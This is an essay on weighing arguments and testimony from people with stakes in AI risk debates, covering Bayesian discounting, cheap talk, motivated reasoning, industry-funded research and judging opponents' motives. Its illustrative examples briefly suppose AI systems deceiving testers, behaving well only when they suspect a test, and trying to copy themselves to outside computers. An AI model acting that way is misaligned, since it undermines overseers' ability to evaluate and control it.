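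Suppose an executive argues that no laboratory test can prove an AI system safe, because a clever enough system might behave well only when it suspects a test. A critic replies that she is trying to impress investors. Perhaps she is, but the reply doesn't address her argument, which would be just as good or bad if a competitor had made it. The critic's mistake is called a circumstantial *ad hominem* fallacy.

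Now suppose she says, "Last week our unreleased model tried to copy itself to another company's computers." Nobody outside the company can check this, so the audience has only her word. It therefore matters a lot whether she would have said it even if it were false, and the critic who brings up investors is offering evidence about that.

Most real arguments mix reasoning that anyone can assess with claims that rest on the speaker's word. For example, an employee of an AI company might say, "Our current model deceived the testers in one trial out of twenty, twice as often as the last one, so the next model will be worse still." Anyone can question the step from two models to a third. But the figures come from her company, and listeners should discount them as they would any other claim by an interested party. It would be silly to reject the whole argument because of her stake, or to accept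 the figures because the reasoning seems sound.

Whether an argument can be checked also depends on the listener. Someone who can't follow a technical argument has to take the expert's word that each step holds, so for her the argument is partly an assertion. She is still better off than if the expert had given no reasons, because people with different stakes, including his rivals, can look for mistakes.

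A speaker with a stake can also mislead people using only true premises and valid steps, by leaving out the case for the other side. Sperber and colleagues think people naturally reason this way, finding support for their own position and scrutinizing other people's. This divides the work efficiently when people with different views all want the right answer, but when everyone agrees, nobody looks for the flaws. A speaker's motive is therefore a good reason to look for the opposing case, even if every step of the argument holds up.

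### Calculating the discount

Assertions need discounting, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers including Goldman have used the rule to explain how a hearer can gain positive reasons for believing testimony.

Suppose a listener hears about a new AI risk and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is serious. It helps to picture 1,000 such risks, of which 200 are serious and 800 aren't. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

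A professor with nothing at stake would warn about 80% of the serious risks and, by mistake, 10% of the others. That makes 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms. Of her 240 warnings, two-thirds are correct, so when she warns about a risk, the listener should raise her estimate from 20% to 67%. As a formula:

P(serious, given a warning) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

A consultant who sells safety audits profits from warning people about risks. If 200 of 1,000 possible risks are serious, and he warns about roughly 95% of those and 70% of the others, he gives about 190 correct warnings and 560 false alarms. His warning therefore raises the probability that a risk is serious only from 20% to about 25%.

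A sales director at an AI company loses commission whenever she warns a customer. She would warn about only 30% of the serious risks and 2% of the others. Of her 76 warnings, 60 are correct, so a warning from her raises the estimate to 79%. That is higher than for the professor, although the sales director keeps quiet about most serious risks.

The last speaker heads an AI company. The listener can't tell whether warnings help or hurt her business. The speaker is as likely to behave like the consultant as like the sales director.

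| Speaker | Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with no stake | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Consultant who gains by warning | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 25% | 4% |
| Sales director who loses by warning | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |
| Company head who may gain or lose | 0.625 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 30% | 13% |

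The only thing the calculation needs to know about the speaker is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the risk is serious than if it isn't. The listener starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the risk is serious. Multiplying by the professor's ratio of 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is 67% again.

The company head's warning gets the listener only to 30%, well below the 52% midpoint between 25% and 79%, because people who gain by warning do it about ten times as often. In the example, the consultant gives 750 warnings and the sales director gives 76. Once the company head has warned, it is about 91% likely that she is the sort who profits from it, so the listener should treat her warning much like the consultant's. The listener would learn a great deal by finding out which sort she is.

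Even the consultant's warning raises the estimate slightly. At worst, his stake makes the warning worthless, which leaves the listener at 20%, but people who say "he would say that, wouldn't he?" often treat his warning as evidence against the danger. A warning should lower the estimate only if the speaker is *more* likely to give it when the risk isn't serious. That is possible, for example if a company talks up imaginary dangers to distract people from real ones, but a critic who thinks so needs evidence of it beyond the fact that the company makes money.

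A speaker's sincerity doesn't change how much weight a warning deserves if the figures in the table stay the same. Suppose two consultants both have the figures given for the consultant above. One knows exactly which risks are serious and lies to win business. The other is honest, but years of selling audits have convinced him that almost everything is dangerous (experiments suggest that incentives can do this to honest people). Their warnings deserve the same weight, and a listener who proved the second man sincere would still be at 25%.

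The difference between the honest consultant and the liar matters for other purposes. The honest consultant will probably hand over genuine test data, and may change his mind if someone shows him he is wrong. The liar may change his story as soon as a different one pays better, and it is reasonable to think worse of him. But these differences are a reason to believe the honest consultant's warning more only if they show that his ratio is better.

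A speaker's silence is also evidence. If the consultant, who warns about nearly everything, has examined a risk and said nothing, the listener's estimate should fall from 20% to 4%. The sales director's silence should lower it only to 15%, because she would probably have kept quiet anyway. So the consultant's silence is the most informative, even though the consultant's warnings are nearly worthless. Silence is evidence only if the speaker has looked into the matter and is free to talk about it. The listener learns nothing from the silence of a consultant who is on vacation or has signed a confidentiality agreement.

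The same reasoning applies to reassurances as to warnings. Imagine a lobbyist for the AI industry who would call a risk trivial in 95% of cases when it isn't serious, and in 70% of cases when it is. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is serious, hearing the lobbyist call it trivial should lower that estimate only to about 16%, so his reassurance is as weak as evidence as the consultant's warning.

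These figures are a bit misleading in their precision, since nobody knows the real probabilities. The sales director's result is especially fragile because it depends on her rarely giving false alarms, and people do sometimes make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. If she would warn about 10% of the harmless risks instead of 2%, perhaps because she is a conscientious worrier, her warning would raise the estimate only to 43%.

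The listener's starting estimate also matters. A listener who started with a 1% estimate of serious danger should end up at about 7% after the professor's warning, while the listener who started at 20% ends up at 67%. They could agree completely about the professor's honesty and skill and still reasonably disagree about the danger.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The calculation treats the speaker's habits as fixed, but speakers adapt to their listeners. If everybody discounts a company's warnings by half, the company can make them twice as strong. Economists study this as cheap talk, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener can't verify. The classic analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

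In a version of their model, only an AI executive knows how dangerous a system is, on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator, who thinks every level equally likely, has to decide how cautious to be. The regulator wants the level of caution to match the danger exactly, while the executive wants it to be 10 points higher. For both of them, big misses are disproportionately bad. Both know everything else about the setup.

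Exact figures won't work. If the regulator took them literally, an executive who knew the danger was 40 would report 50. The regulator would expect this and subtract 10, so the executive would report 60, and before long the figures would mean nothing.

But the executive can still honestly choose between two vague words. Say she uses "low" for anything under 30 and "high" for anything above it. The regulator does best by aiming for the middle of each range, so he responds to "low" with 15 points of caution and to "high" with 65. If the true danger is 20, the executive would like 30. Saying "low" leaves her 15 points short, but she can't exaggerate slightly, and "high" would overshoot by 35, so she tells the truth. If the true danger is exactly 30, she would like 40, which is 25 points from either response, so the line between the two words falls there.

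How much the executive can tell the regulator depends on how far apart their wishes are. If she wanted only 5 extra points of caution, they could use three words instead of two. If she wanted 25 or more, her statements would carry no information, and the regulator should ignore them. The same is true if the executive wants less caution than the regulator does.

A company executive's rough comparison, such as "this system is more dangerous than our last one", may therefore deserve belief even when her exact probability of disaster doesn't. But the model assumes that the regulator knows the direction and size of the executive's bias, and with AI companies even the direction is disputed. It also assumes that the executive knows the truth and faces no penalty if caught misleading the regulator. Sperber and colleagues point out that people who repeatedly deal with the same audience can damage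 their reputation by misleading it. That risk should discourage false claims that someone can check next year, but it does much less to discourage false claims about human extinction.

A costly signal avoids some of these problems. It is an act by which an insincere person would lose more than he gained. A billionaire who gives $10,000 to AI safety research might easily have done it for the publicity. If he shut down a profitable product, saying he thought it was dangerous, that would be much harder to explain as a pose.

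Costly signals are mainly evidence that a speaker is sincere, and listeners can easily overrate them as evidence that the speaker is right. Take an engineer who resigns in protest, as some AI staff have done, giving up their shares. Suppose 80% of engineers like her would come to believe in the danger if it were real, and 40% would if it weren't. Suppose also that 30% of those who believed in it would resign, and 1% of those who didn't. If the listener starts out 20% sure that the danger is real, her resignation should make the listener about 97% sure that she believes in it, but only 32% sure that it is real. To get much above 32%, the listener would need to know that engineers like her are good at judging the danger, which a resignation can't show.

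### When many speakers agree

A warning seems more convincing when many people give it, and sometimes it is. If a second, equally good professor examined the same risk independently and also warned about it, the listener should multiply her odds by 8 again. They would go from 2:1 to 16:1, and her estimate would rise from 67% to 94%.

Suppose the second professor always repeats what the first one says. He would have repeated the warning whether or not the risk was serious, so his warning adds nothing and the estimate stays at 67%. A thousand more like him wouldn't change it. Goldman likewise argues that many agreeing experts add little if they aren't independent of each other. If the second professor instead copies his colleague half the time and makes up his own mind otherwise, his agreement raises the estimate to 77%.

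An expert can talk to her colleagues and still be independent of them in this sense, as long as she would have disagreed if they had been wrong. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper, repeats the experiments and would have announced a failure has added evidence, even though she got the idea from him.

Outsiders often can't see who is copying whom. Sperber and colleagues describe how a belief can spread from a single source through people who each trust the person before them. The belief then looks like a wide consensus, but it is only as reliable as its source, and may become less reliable as the wording changes. Reputations spread in the same way, which helps famous skeptics as much as famous alarmists. A listener may trust an AI expert because everyone says he is brilliant, when most of them say so because everyone else does.

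Speakers who share a stake may also raise the same false alarms. Seven consultants who sell safety audits could together provide slightly more evidence than one disinterested professor, because 1.36 to the seventh power is about 8.5, but only if they investigated separately and one consultant's false alarm made another's no more likely. People in the same business tend to go to the same conferences and read the same reports, and if a scare is good for sales, it is good for all of them at once.

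Agreement between people with opposite stakes is stronger evidence, though mostly because of one of them. If the consultant and the sales director independently warned about the same risk, the listener's estimate should be 84%, but the sales director's warning alone would have raised it to 79%.

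## How incentives shape what sincere people believe and who is heard

Incentives can distort a debate even when nobody lies, so a listener could establish that every speaker was sincere and still be badly misled. Incentives can change what people sincerely believe, as they did with the honest consultant who sold safety audits. They can also affect who is heard without changing anyone's mind, because researchers whose views suit a funder may get more money and attention than those whose views don't.

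### How people come to believe what suits them

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what one wants to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of it in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people hold on to a conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer. But wanting the conclusion influences which memories they recall, which rules of thumb they apply and how hard they search for flaws in the evidence. Because this feels like ordinary thinking, they come away convinced that they have been objective.

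In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article saying that caffeine could cause a serious disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, whom the article did not describe as at risk, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the disease as mild.

The same thing could happen in an AI company. An executive who hopes a new model is safe might accept a good test result after one reading, but ask her team to check a bad one. The team would often find a mistake, because most tests contain a few. Each request is reasonable, but she learns only about the mistakes in the bad results. A campaigner who expects a catastrophe could do the reverse, looking for flaws in every reassuring result and passing on the alarming ones unread.

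### Bias, or a different starting point?

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand think many studies of motivated reasoning don't show what they seem to show. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), they discuss experiments in which people rate a study more highly when its result suits their political party. But supporters of different parties differ in their prior beliefs as well as in what they want to be true, and it is reasonable to doubt a surprising result. For example, a woman who wants to be thinner will still distrust bathroom scales that read twenty pounds, because she already knows she weighs more.

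Suppose Ana and Tom both read a study reporting that AI systems deceive their testers. Before reading it, Ana thought there was an 80% chance that this was true, and Tom thought there was a 5% chance. They agree that half of the studies of this question are sound, that a sound study is right 90% of the time, and that a shoddy one is right 50% of the time. For Ana, a sound study had a 74% chance of reporting deception (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a shoddy one had a 50% chance. She should therefore think the study is 60% likely to be sound, since 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 0.60.

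The same calculation gives Tom only 22%. If the study had found no deception, Ana should have thought it 34% likely to be sound, and Tom 63%. Neither cares which answer is true, yet anyone who saw only their ratings would think both were biased.

Kunda's caffeine drinkers may have had reasons like Tom's. A woman who has drunk six cups of coffee a day for years without harm has some evidence that it is safe for her. The comparisons with the men and with the mild disease make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because the women chose how much caffeine to consume.

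The same problem comes up in judging people who argue about AI. A company scientist who dismisses an alarming experiment may be protecting the value of his shares, or he may have watched ten years of similar alarms come to nothing, and his dismissal would look the same either way.

Researchers can test whether incentives change people's beliefs by deciding at random what each person will want to be true. If a coin toss decides each person's side, the two groups start out with the same beliefs on average, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the side they were given.

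### People who get their side by chance

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a series of experiments with various colleagues in which two people read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and every five minutes of delay cost them both legal fees. If they failed, the motorcyclist got whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, which turned out to be $30,560. Before bargaining, both guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for a good guess.

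*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people playing the motorcyclist guessed almost twice as much, on average, as people playing the driver. Pairs whose guesses were far apart tended not to reach a deal. In the paper's experiment, the average gap was about $6,600 for pairs who settled and $41,800 for pairs who didn't.

Stubbornness could also explain that link, if stubborn people both make extreme guesses and refuse to settle. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version of the experiment that addressed this. Some participants learned their role before reading the case. Others read the case and guessed the award first, then learned their role just before bargaining. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Both groups should have contained similar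 shares of stubborn people, so the difference seems to come from reading the case with a side to defend. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got broadly the same results.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Telling people about the bias didn't help; they expected their opponents to suffer from it but thought they were immune. The participants were business students bargaining for points toward a course grade, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people with more at stake. Still, asking an AI executive or a campaigner for the weakest points in her own case is probably more useful than asking her whether she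 is biased.

Incentives can sway professionals too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five descriptions of doubtful bookkeeping. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21% of the time. The difference was modest, and the two groups' own estimates of the right figures did not differ significantly. But the auditors had no real client to please, and the consent form had mentioned bias, so they had good reason to be on their guard.

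In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had members of the public act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. All of them read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters their own valuations. They earned a bonus for coming close to the valuation of a panel of finance professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only about an eighth of the gap.

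Some of these agents got a fixed fee, some earned more if their client did well, and some hoped that the client would hire them again. These differences in pay had no significant effect on their private valuations. Simply working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. There were only 56 agents and they stood to gain only a few dollars, so the result doesn't show that shares worth millions of dollars have no effect on people's beliefs. But it suggests that a campaigner who earns a fixed salary and owns no shares could still be biased.

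Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing. Max Bazerman had argued earlier, in his testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, that because the bias is unconscious, threatening auditors with penalties won't remove it, and publicizing their conflicts of interest probably won't either. Publicizing the conflicts does at least let other people know to be careful.

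Incentives may shape sincere beliefs because people are more persuasive when they believe what they are saying. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), in two experiments with 688 participants in all. Everyone took a difficult test. Half of them then learned that they could earn money by persuading other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before any of these conversations, this half privately rated their own performance more highly than the other half did. The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback on their results, and those whose confidence it happened to raise were more persuasive afterwards.

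In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi then surveyed participants in international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign debaters to a side of each motion. Debaters shifted their beliefs about the relevant facts toward their assigned side and became more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of listening to the other side, and offering ten times as much money for accurate answers didn't remove them.

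Random assignment answers the objection about different starting points, but it doesn't show that wishful thinking is the whole explanation. A debater who has spent her preparation time collecting arguments for one side knows more arguments for that side. A perfect reasoner would allow for having searched on only one side, but people evidently don't allow for it enough. For someone deciding how much to believe a company's spokesman, it hardly matters whether he believes his case because he wanted to or because he has spent all day rehearsing it.

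These experiments lasted a few hours at most, while people work in AI for years. The longer exposure might make the effect much larger, or experience might correct it. Outside experiments, people also choose their own side. Someone who thinks that building powerful AI is reckless will rarely apply for a job building it, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will rarely join a campaign against it. The staff of an AI company would therefore mostly believe in its work even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

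### Funding the right honest people

Companies can use this kind of sorting to influence science. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). A company looks for honest researchers whose methods or views already suit it, funds them, and otherwise leaves them alone.

Their main example is a class of heart drugs, also described in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018). Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they worked very well. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. The industry had funded the research on heartbeats. The researchers who did it weren't corrupt, and measuring heartbeats was sensible, since irregular ones can be dangerous.

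Suppose 50 teams study the drug by measuring heartbeats, 50 study it by counting deaths, and each team publishes one paper a year. A company then gives the heartbeat teams enough money for each to publish three a year. The year's literature now has 150 papers that make the drug look good and 50 that make it look bad. If papers attract students, and students copy their teachers' methods, the next generation might have 75 teams that measure heartbeats and 25 that count deaths. With the same grants, they would publish 225 papers and 25, a ratio of nine to one, even though no researcher had changed her method or her mind.

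A company can also fund good research on a different subject. Tobacco companies, for instance, funded sound research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. In AI, a company that wanted its models to look controllable could fund teams that study how models behave in ordinary use and ignore teams that try to provoke them into misbehaving. A company that sells protection against rogue AI would do the opposite. Both could truthfully say they had never interfered with anyone's results.

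### Passing on only the studies that suit you

Publicizing other people's findings can be even cheaper than funding research. Weatherall and colleagues studied this with a computer model in which scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, with a new one that in fact works slightly more often. Scientists who think the new treatment is probably better try it on a few patients and share the results with colleagues. They all revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the process repeats. Policymakers do no research. They start out skeptical, hear from some of the scientists, and revise their beliefs by the same rule.

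The model also has a propagandist, who wants policymakers to stick with the old treatment. He sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly. He never invents a result or tries to influence the scientists. Even so, in many of the simulations the scientists correctly became almost certain that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

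For example, suppose an old tool for detecting AI misbehavior catches half of all incidents and a new one catches 60%. Twenty honest teams each try the new tool on ten incidents. A typical team sees it catch six, but each team has about a 17% chance of seeing it catch fewer than five, which makes it look worse than the old one. Usually about three of the twenty teams will get this unlucky result.

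A policymaker thinks there is a 25% chance that the new tool catches 60% of incidents and a 75% chance that it catches 40%. Each catch multiplies her odds in favor of the higher rate by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each miss divides them by 1.5. She first hears from two typical teams, who each report six catches and four misses. Her odds rise from 1:3 to about 1.7:1, or a 63% chance.

Then the company that makes the old tool sends her three real studies, in which the new tool caught four, four and three incidents out of ten. That is eight more misses than catches, so her odds fall by a factor of about 26 and her estimate drops to 6%. If she had read all twenty studies, she would have been almost certain that the new tool was better.

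Small studies make this much easier. Suppose researchers can test the new tool on a total of 1,000 incidents. If 100 teams test it on ten incidents each, about 17 of them will get a misleading result that the old tool's maker can pass on. If ten teams test it on 100 incidents each, each team has only a 1.7% chance of a misleading result, and there is an 84% chance that no team gets one. A propagandist who does his own research should therefore split it into the smallest studies he can. At the extreme, he could run 1,000 studies of one incident each and publish only the 400 or so in which the tool failed.

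More research doesn't necessarily help. Weatherall and colleagues found that if policymakers keep listening to the same few scientists while the field grows, the propagandist can choose from more results that are misleading by chance. More research does help if policymakers listen to more scientists, or if the difference between the treatments is large. For many questions about AI risk, effects are hard to measure and single results can point either way, so both an alarmist and an optimist can find plenty of real studies to quote.

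The policymakers in the model are oddly naive, though. They use Bayes' rule, but they treat the propagandist's studies like anybody else's. Suppose the policymaker in the example knew that the company had searched all twenty studies and sent her every one that made the new tool look bad. If the tool really caught only 40% of incidents, about thirteen of the studies should have looked bad, but the company found only three. She should conclude that the new tool is probably better, so the company's message would have backfired.

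Asking how many studies were done in total is a good defense against selective sharing only when someone can answer, and often nobody can because the other studies are unpublished in a company's files. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could adjust for filtered evidence, but leave the method to future work. Their model shows that selective sharing can mislead people who reason well from what they see, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

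Well-intentioned people can also filter evidence. In another version of the model, policymakers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still reach the truth eventually, but more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. A newspaper that matches every worried AI researcher with an unworried one gives readers a fair picture if the evidence is evenly balanced, but may be making the same mistake as the journalist if it is lopsided.

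### What researchers have measured

The link between money and findings is best documented in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical-evidence organization Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies had favorable results 1.27 times as often as the others, and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. At the second ratio, if 60 out of 100 independent studies had favorable conclusions about a drug, about 80 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the gap.

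Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to spend money on the drugs that look most promising. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak rival, or not publish a disappointing trial. A reader of one well-conducted study can't easily tell which of these has happened.

Technology companies also own most of the data needed to study the harms of their products, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. The companies can publish only the flattering part of their internal research and choose which academics get access. An observer of one collaboration between Meta and academics called it "independence by permission".

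Companies can also demand stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. In a study of users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as statistically significant at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold. (The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong by luck if there is no real effect.) A later study by Meta and academic partners estimated that leaving its platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested, so they treated the result as not significant, even though it would have met the threshold used for the benefit. Correcting in this way is good practice, and neither study is outrageous on its own, but readers who compare the published benefits with the published harms will get the wrong impression.

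Bak-Coleman and colleagues were arguing a case in that paper, mostly with examples from social media. In a follow-up, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) counted the industry ties in 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and similar journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the papers mentioned a tie anywhere.

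The support was also concentrated, as we would expect from industrial selection. The best-connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Ties to companies were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame their users, but the study can't rule out that research on users simply depends more on the companies' cooperation.

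For AI itself, the figures mostly cover who is involved in the research rather than what they find. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author from a company, rising to more than one in three by 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They found a much lower rate of industry involvement, about 10% from 2018 on, because they counted only papers that thanked a company for funding.

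Industry-funded papers were more influential, though. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers were slightly more likely to cite each other. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies hiring the best researchers and giving them the biggest computers.

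Neither study tested whether company money leads to conclusions that companies like, so neither is evidence that AI research is biased. The result a sponsor wants is usually obvious in medicine but can be less clear in AI, where a paper showing that a model can do something alarming might frighten regulators or impress investors. A Cochrane-style comparison for AI would need to sort papers by their conclusions, such as whether a safety method works or how dangerous a model is, and then check whether authors with company ties reach different conclusions. It would also need to include what companies publish on their own websites, which conference data leave out.

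### Could charitable funding do the same?

Industrial selection doesn't depend on profit. A foundation that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will naturally fund researchers who agree, since they have the most ideas about how to prevent one. Suppose that 30 out of 100 AI researchers think the danger is serious and 70 don't. The foundation funds 20 of the worried ones and two of the others, and these 22 people become known as the experts on AI safety. A journalist who surveys them will report that 91% of experts think the danger is serious, a figure that mostly reflects the foundation's choices.

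A funder who thinks talk of extinction distracts from bias and surveillance, or a think tank whose donors dislike regulation, could create the opposite consensus in the same way.

This kind of selection is partly unavoidable. People study what they think is important, and nobody dismisses cancer researchers because nearly all of them think cancer is serious. Selection also doesn't affect the quality of anyone's arguments or experiments, which outsiders can check. But it makes a head count of AI safety researchers weak evidence about the size of the danger, and the same is true of a head count of critics supported by other funders.

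A drug company loses money if its drug fails, but a foundation that learned AI was safe could spend its money on malaria instead. It therefore has a reason to pay people to prove it wrong, and some funders have done so. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work, held an essay contest to find arguments that might change its views on AI, and gave prizes to several essays that argued the danger was lower. But a foundation's staff and the researchers it supports may have built their careers on AI risk, so they would have more to lose than the foundation if AI turned out to be safe.

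Donors may also have their own interests. If AI safety groups come to depend on people who got rich from AI shares, those donors might sincerely prefer researchers who think that AI is very dangerous and that responsible companies should build it anyway. Researchers who want the companies to stop, or who think the danger is nonsense, would then find it harder to get grants. This wouldn't be visible in the existing figures, because Gnewuch and Ruas put charities in the same category as governments, wherever the charities' money came from. A better test would be to compare foundations' accepted and rejected applications, but foundations seldom publish their rejections.

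## Judging other people's motives

Funding can skew a debate even when everyone in it is honest, but people in the middle of an argument are more likely to conclude that their opponents are greedy or malicious. Sometimes they are right. But nobody can see another person's motives, so people have to guess them from what their opponents do, what their opponents stand to gain, and what they themselves would be thinking in the same position.

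### What people think drives their opponents

A campaigner who finds it obvious that AI could escape human control may assume it is also obvious to the head of an AI company, who is clever and has read the same research. When he denies it, she may conclude that he is lying for money. *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) describes how people project their own knowledge onto others and then attribute the disagreement to bad character. The executive can make the same mistake about her.

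In 2005 the psychologist Glenn Reeder and his colleagues studied how people explain their opponents' views on moral and political questions. In Ballantyne and Ditto's summary, people tended to attribute those views to self-interest and other bad motives, especially those who cared most about the issue. Both supporters and opponents of the Iraq war did this, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted by Stanford CIS (2007). Reeder told the paper that people are "really bad" at putting themselves in other people's places.

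Reeder's participants even doubted that their opponents knew their own motives. That suspicion is hard to rebut, because a sincere denial doesn't count against it. It has some basis, since incentives can bias people without their noticing, but anyone who holds it should also doubt that she knows her own motives.

People also judge the motives of whole groups. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why a party gets into political conflict. Half rated their own party's motives and half rated the other party's, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, people gave their own party 4.5 for love of its own side (empathy, compassion and kindness) and 3.6 for hatred of its opponents. They gave the other party 3.5 for love and 4.6 for hatred.

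Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern when the researchers asked why each side supported violence across the Gaza border. Palestinians, though, rated love and hatred almost equally as motives for their own side, at 3.34 and 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Waytz and colleagues use the word "bias" for a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily an error. If Democrats say that they act out of love and Republicans say that Democrats act out of hatred, at least one group is wrong, but the ratings don't show which. People may be too hard on their opponents or too easy on themselves. Hatred can also be an important motive, as Weisel and Böhm found in experiments with sports fans and supporters of political parties (*“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*). They found that its role depends partly on how hostile the groups are and whether the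 conflict is about morality.

The pattern seems solid. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found it again in two groups of more than 600 American partisans. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but no better of their own party's. Feeling threatened may have lowered their opinion of the other party's motives, or their low opinion may have made the party seem threatening. If the threat came first, arguments about AI are a bad setting for judging motives, because one side fears for everyone's life and the other for its industry.

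Opponents also tend to misjudge each other's beliefs. Chambers, Baron and Inman (2006) found that partisans in debates over abortion and politics exaggerated how much they disagreed, especially about the values that mattered most to their own side. By analogy, a campaigner might underestimate how much an executive cares about human survival, and the executive might underestimate how much the campaigner cares about curing diseases.

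Asking people to be more understanding may not help much. In another of the studies, some Israelis were told to take a Palestinian's perspective or to feel empathy, but their answers were no different from other participants', according to Waytz and colleagues' main paper and *Supporting Information*. Money worked better with American partisans. When the researchers offered them a bonus for judging the other party accurately, the average rating for hatred fell from 5.3 to 4.4 and the rating for love rose from 3.9 to 4.7, close to the ratings people gave their own party. This suggests that people can give a kinder account of their opponents when they have a reason to try. It doesn't prove that the new ratings were accurate, and some participants may simply have guessed which answer would earn the bonus.

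### Choosing the worst motive

An executive who warns about AI might want both to protect the public and to raise her company's share price. In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) tested whether people assume the worse of two motives is the main one.

Each of 323 participants read one of four short stories. In one, a politician wants to hire a computer engineer, partly to help him because he has lost his job and partly so that he will send messages telling her opponent's supporters to vote on the wrong day. He refuses to send the messages. She can still help him by hiring him for ordinary maintenance work, or she can hire a hacker who will mislead the voters. Participants predicted her choice, said what they would do themselves, and rated both motives from -10 (very bad) to +10 (very good).

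People were more likely to expect a character to act on the bad motive the worse they thought it was compared with the good one (p = 0.016). They also expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would. The analysis allowed for the possibility that people were just choosing the more extreme motive, as they would if they expected a character who wanted both to end world hunger and to mildly annoy a coworker to act on the first.

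Walmsley and O'Madagain then published a plan for a larger experiment and ran it with 967 people, using the four old stories and eight new ones. This time people didn't favor the worse motive overall. They did in the old stories, but not in the new ones. The researchers threw out 41% of the responses, mostly because people had failed attention checks or taken the test twice, and they warn that this casts some doubt on the data.

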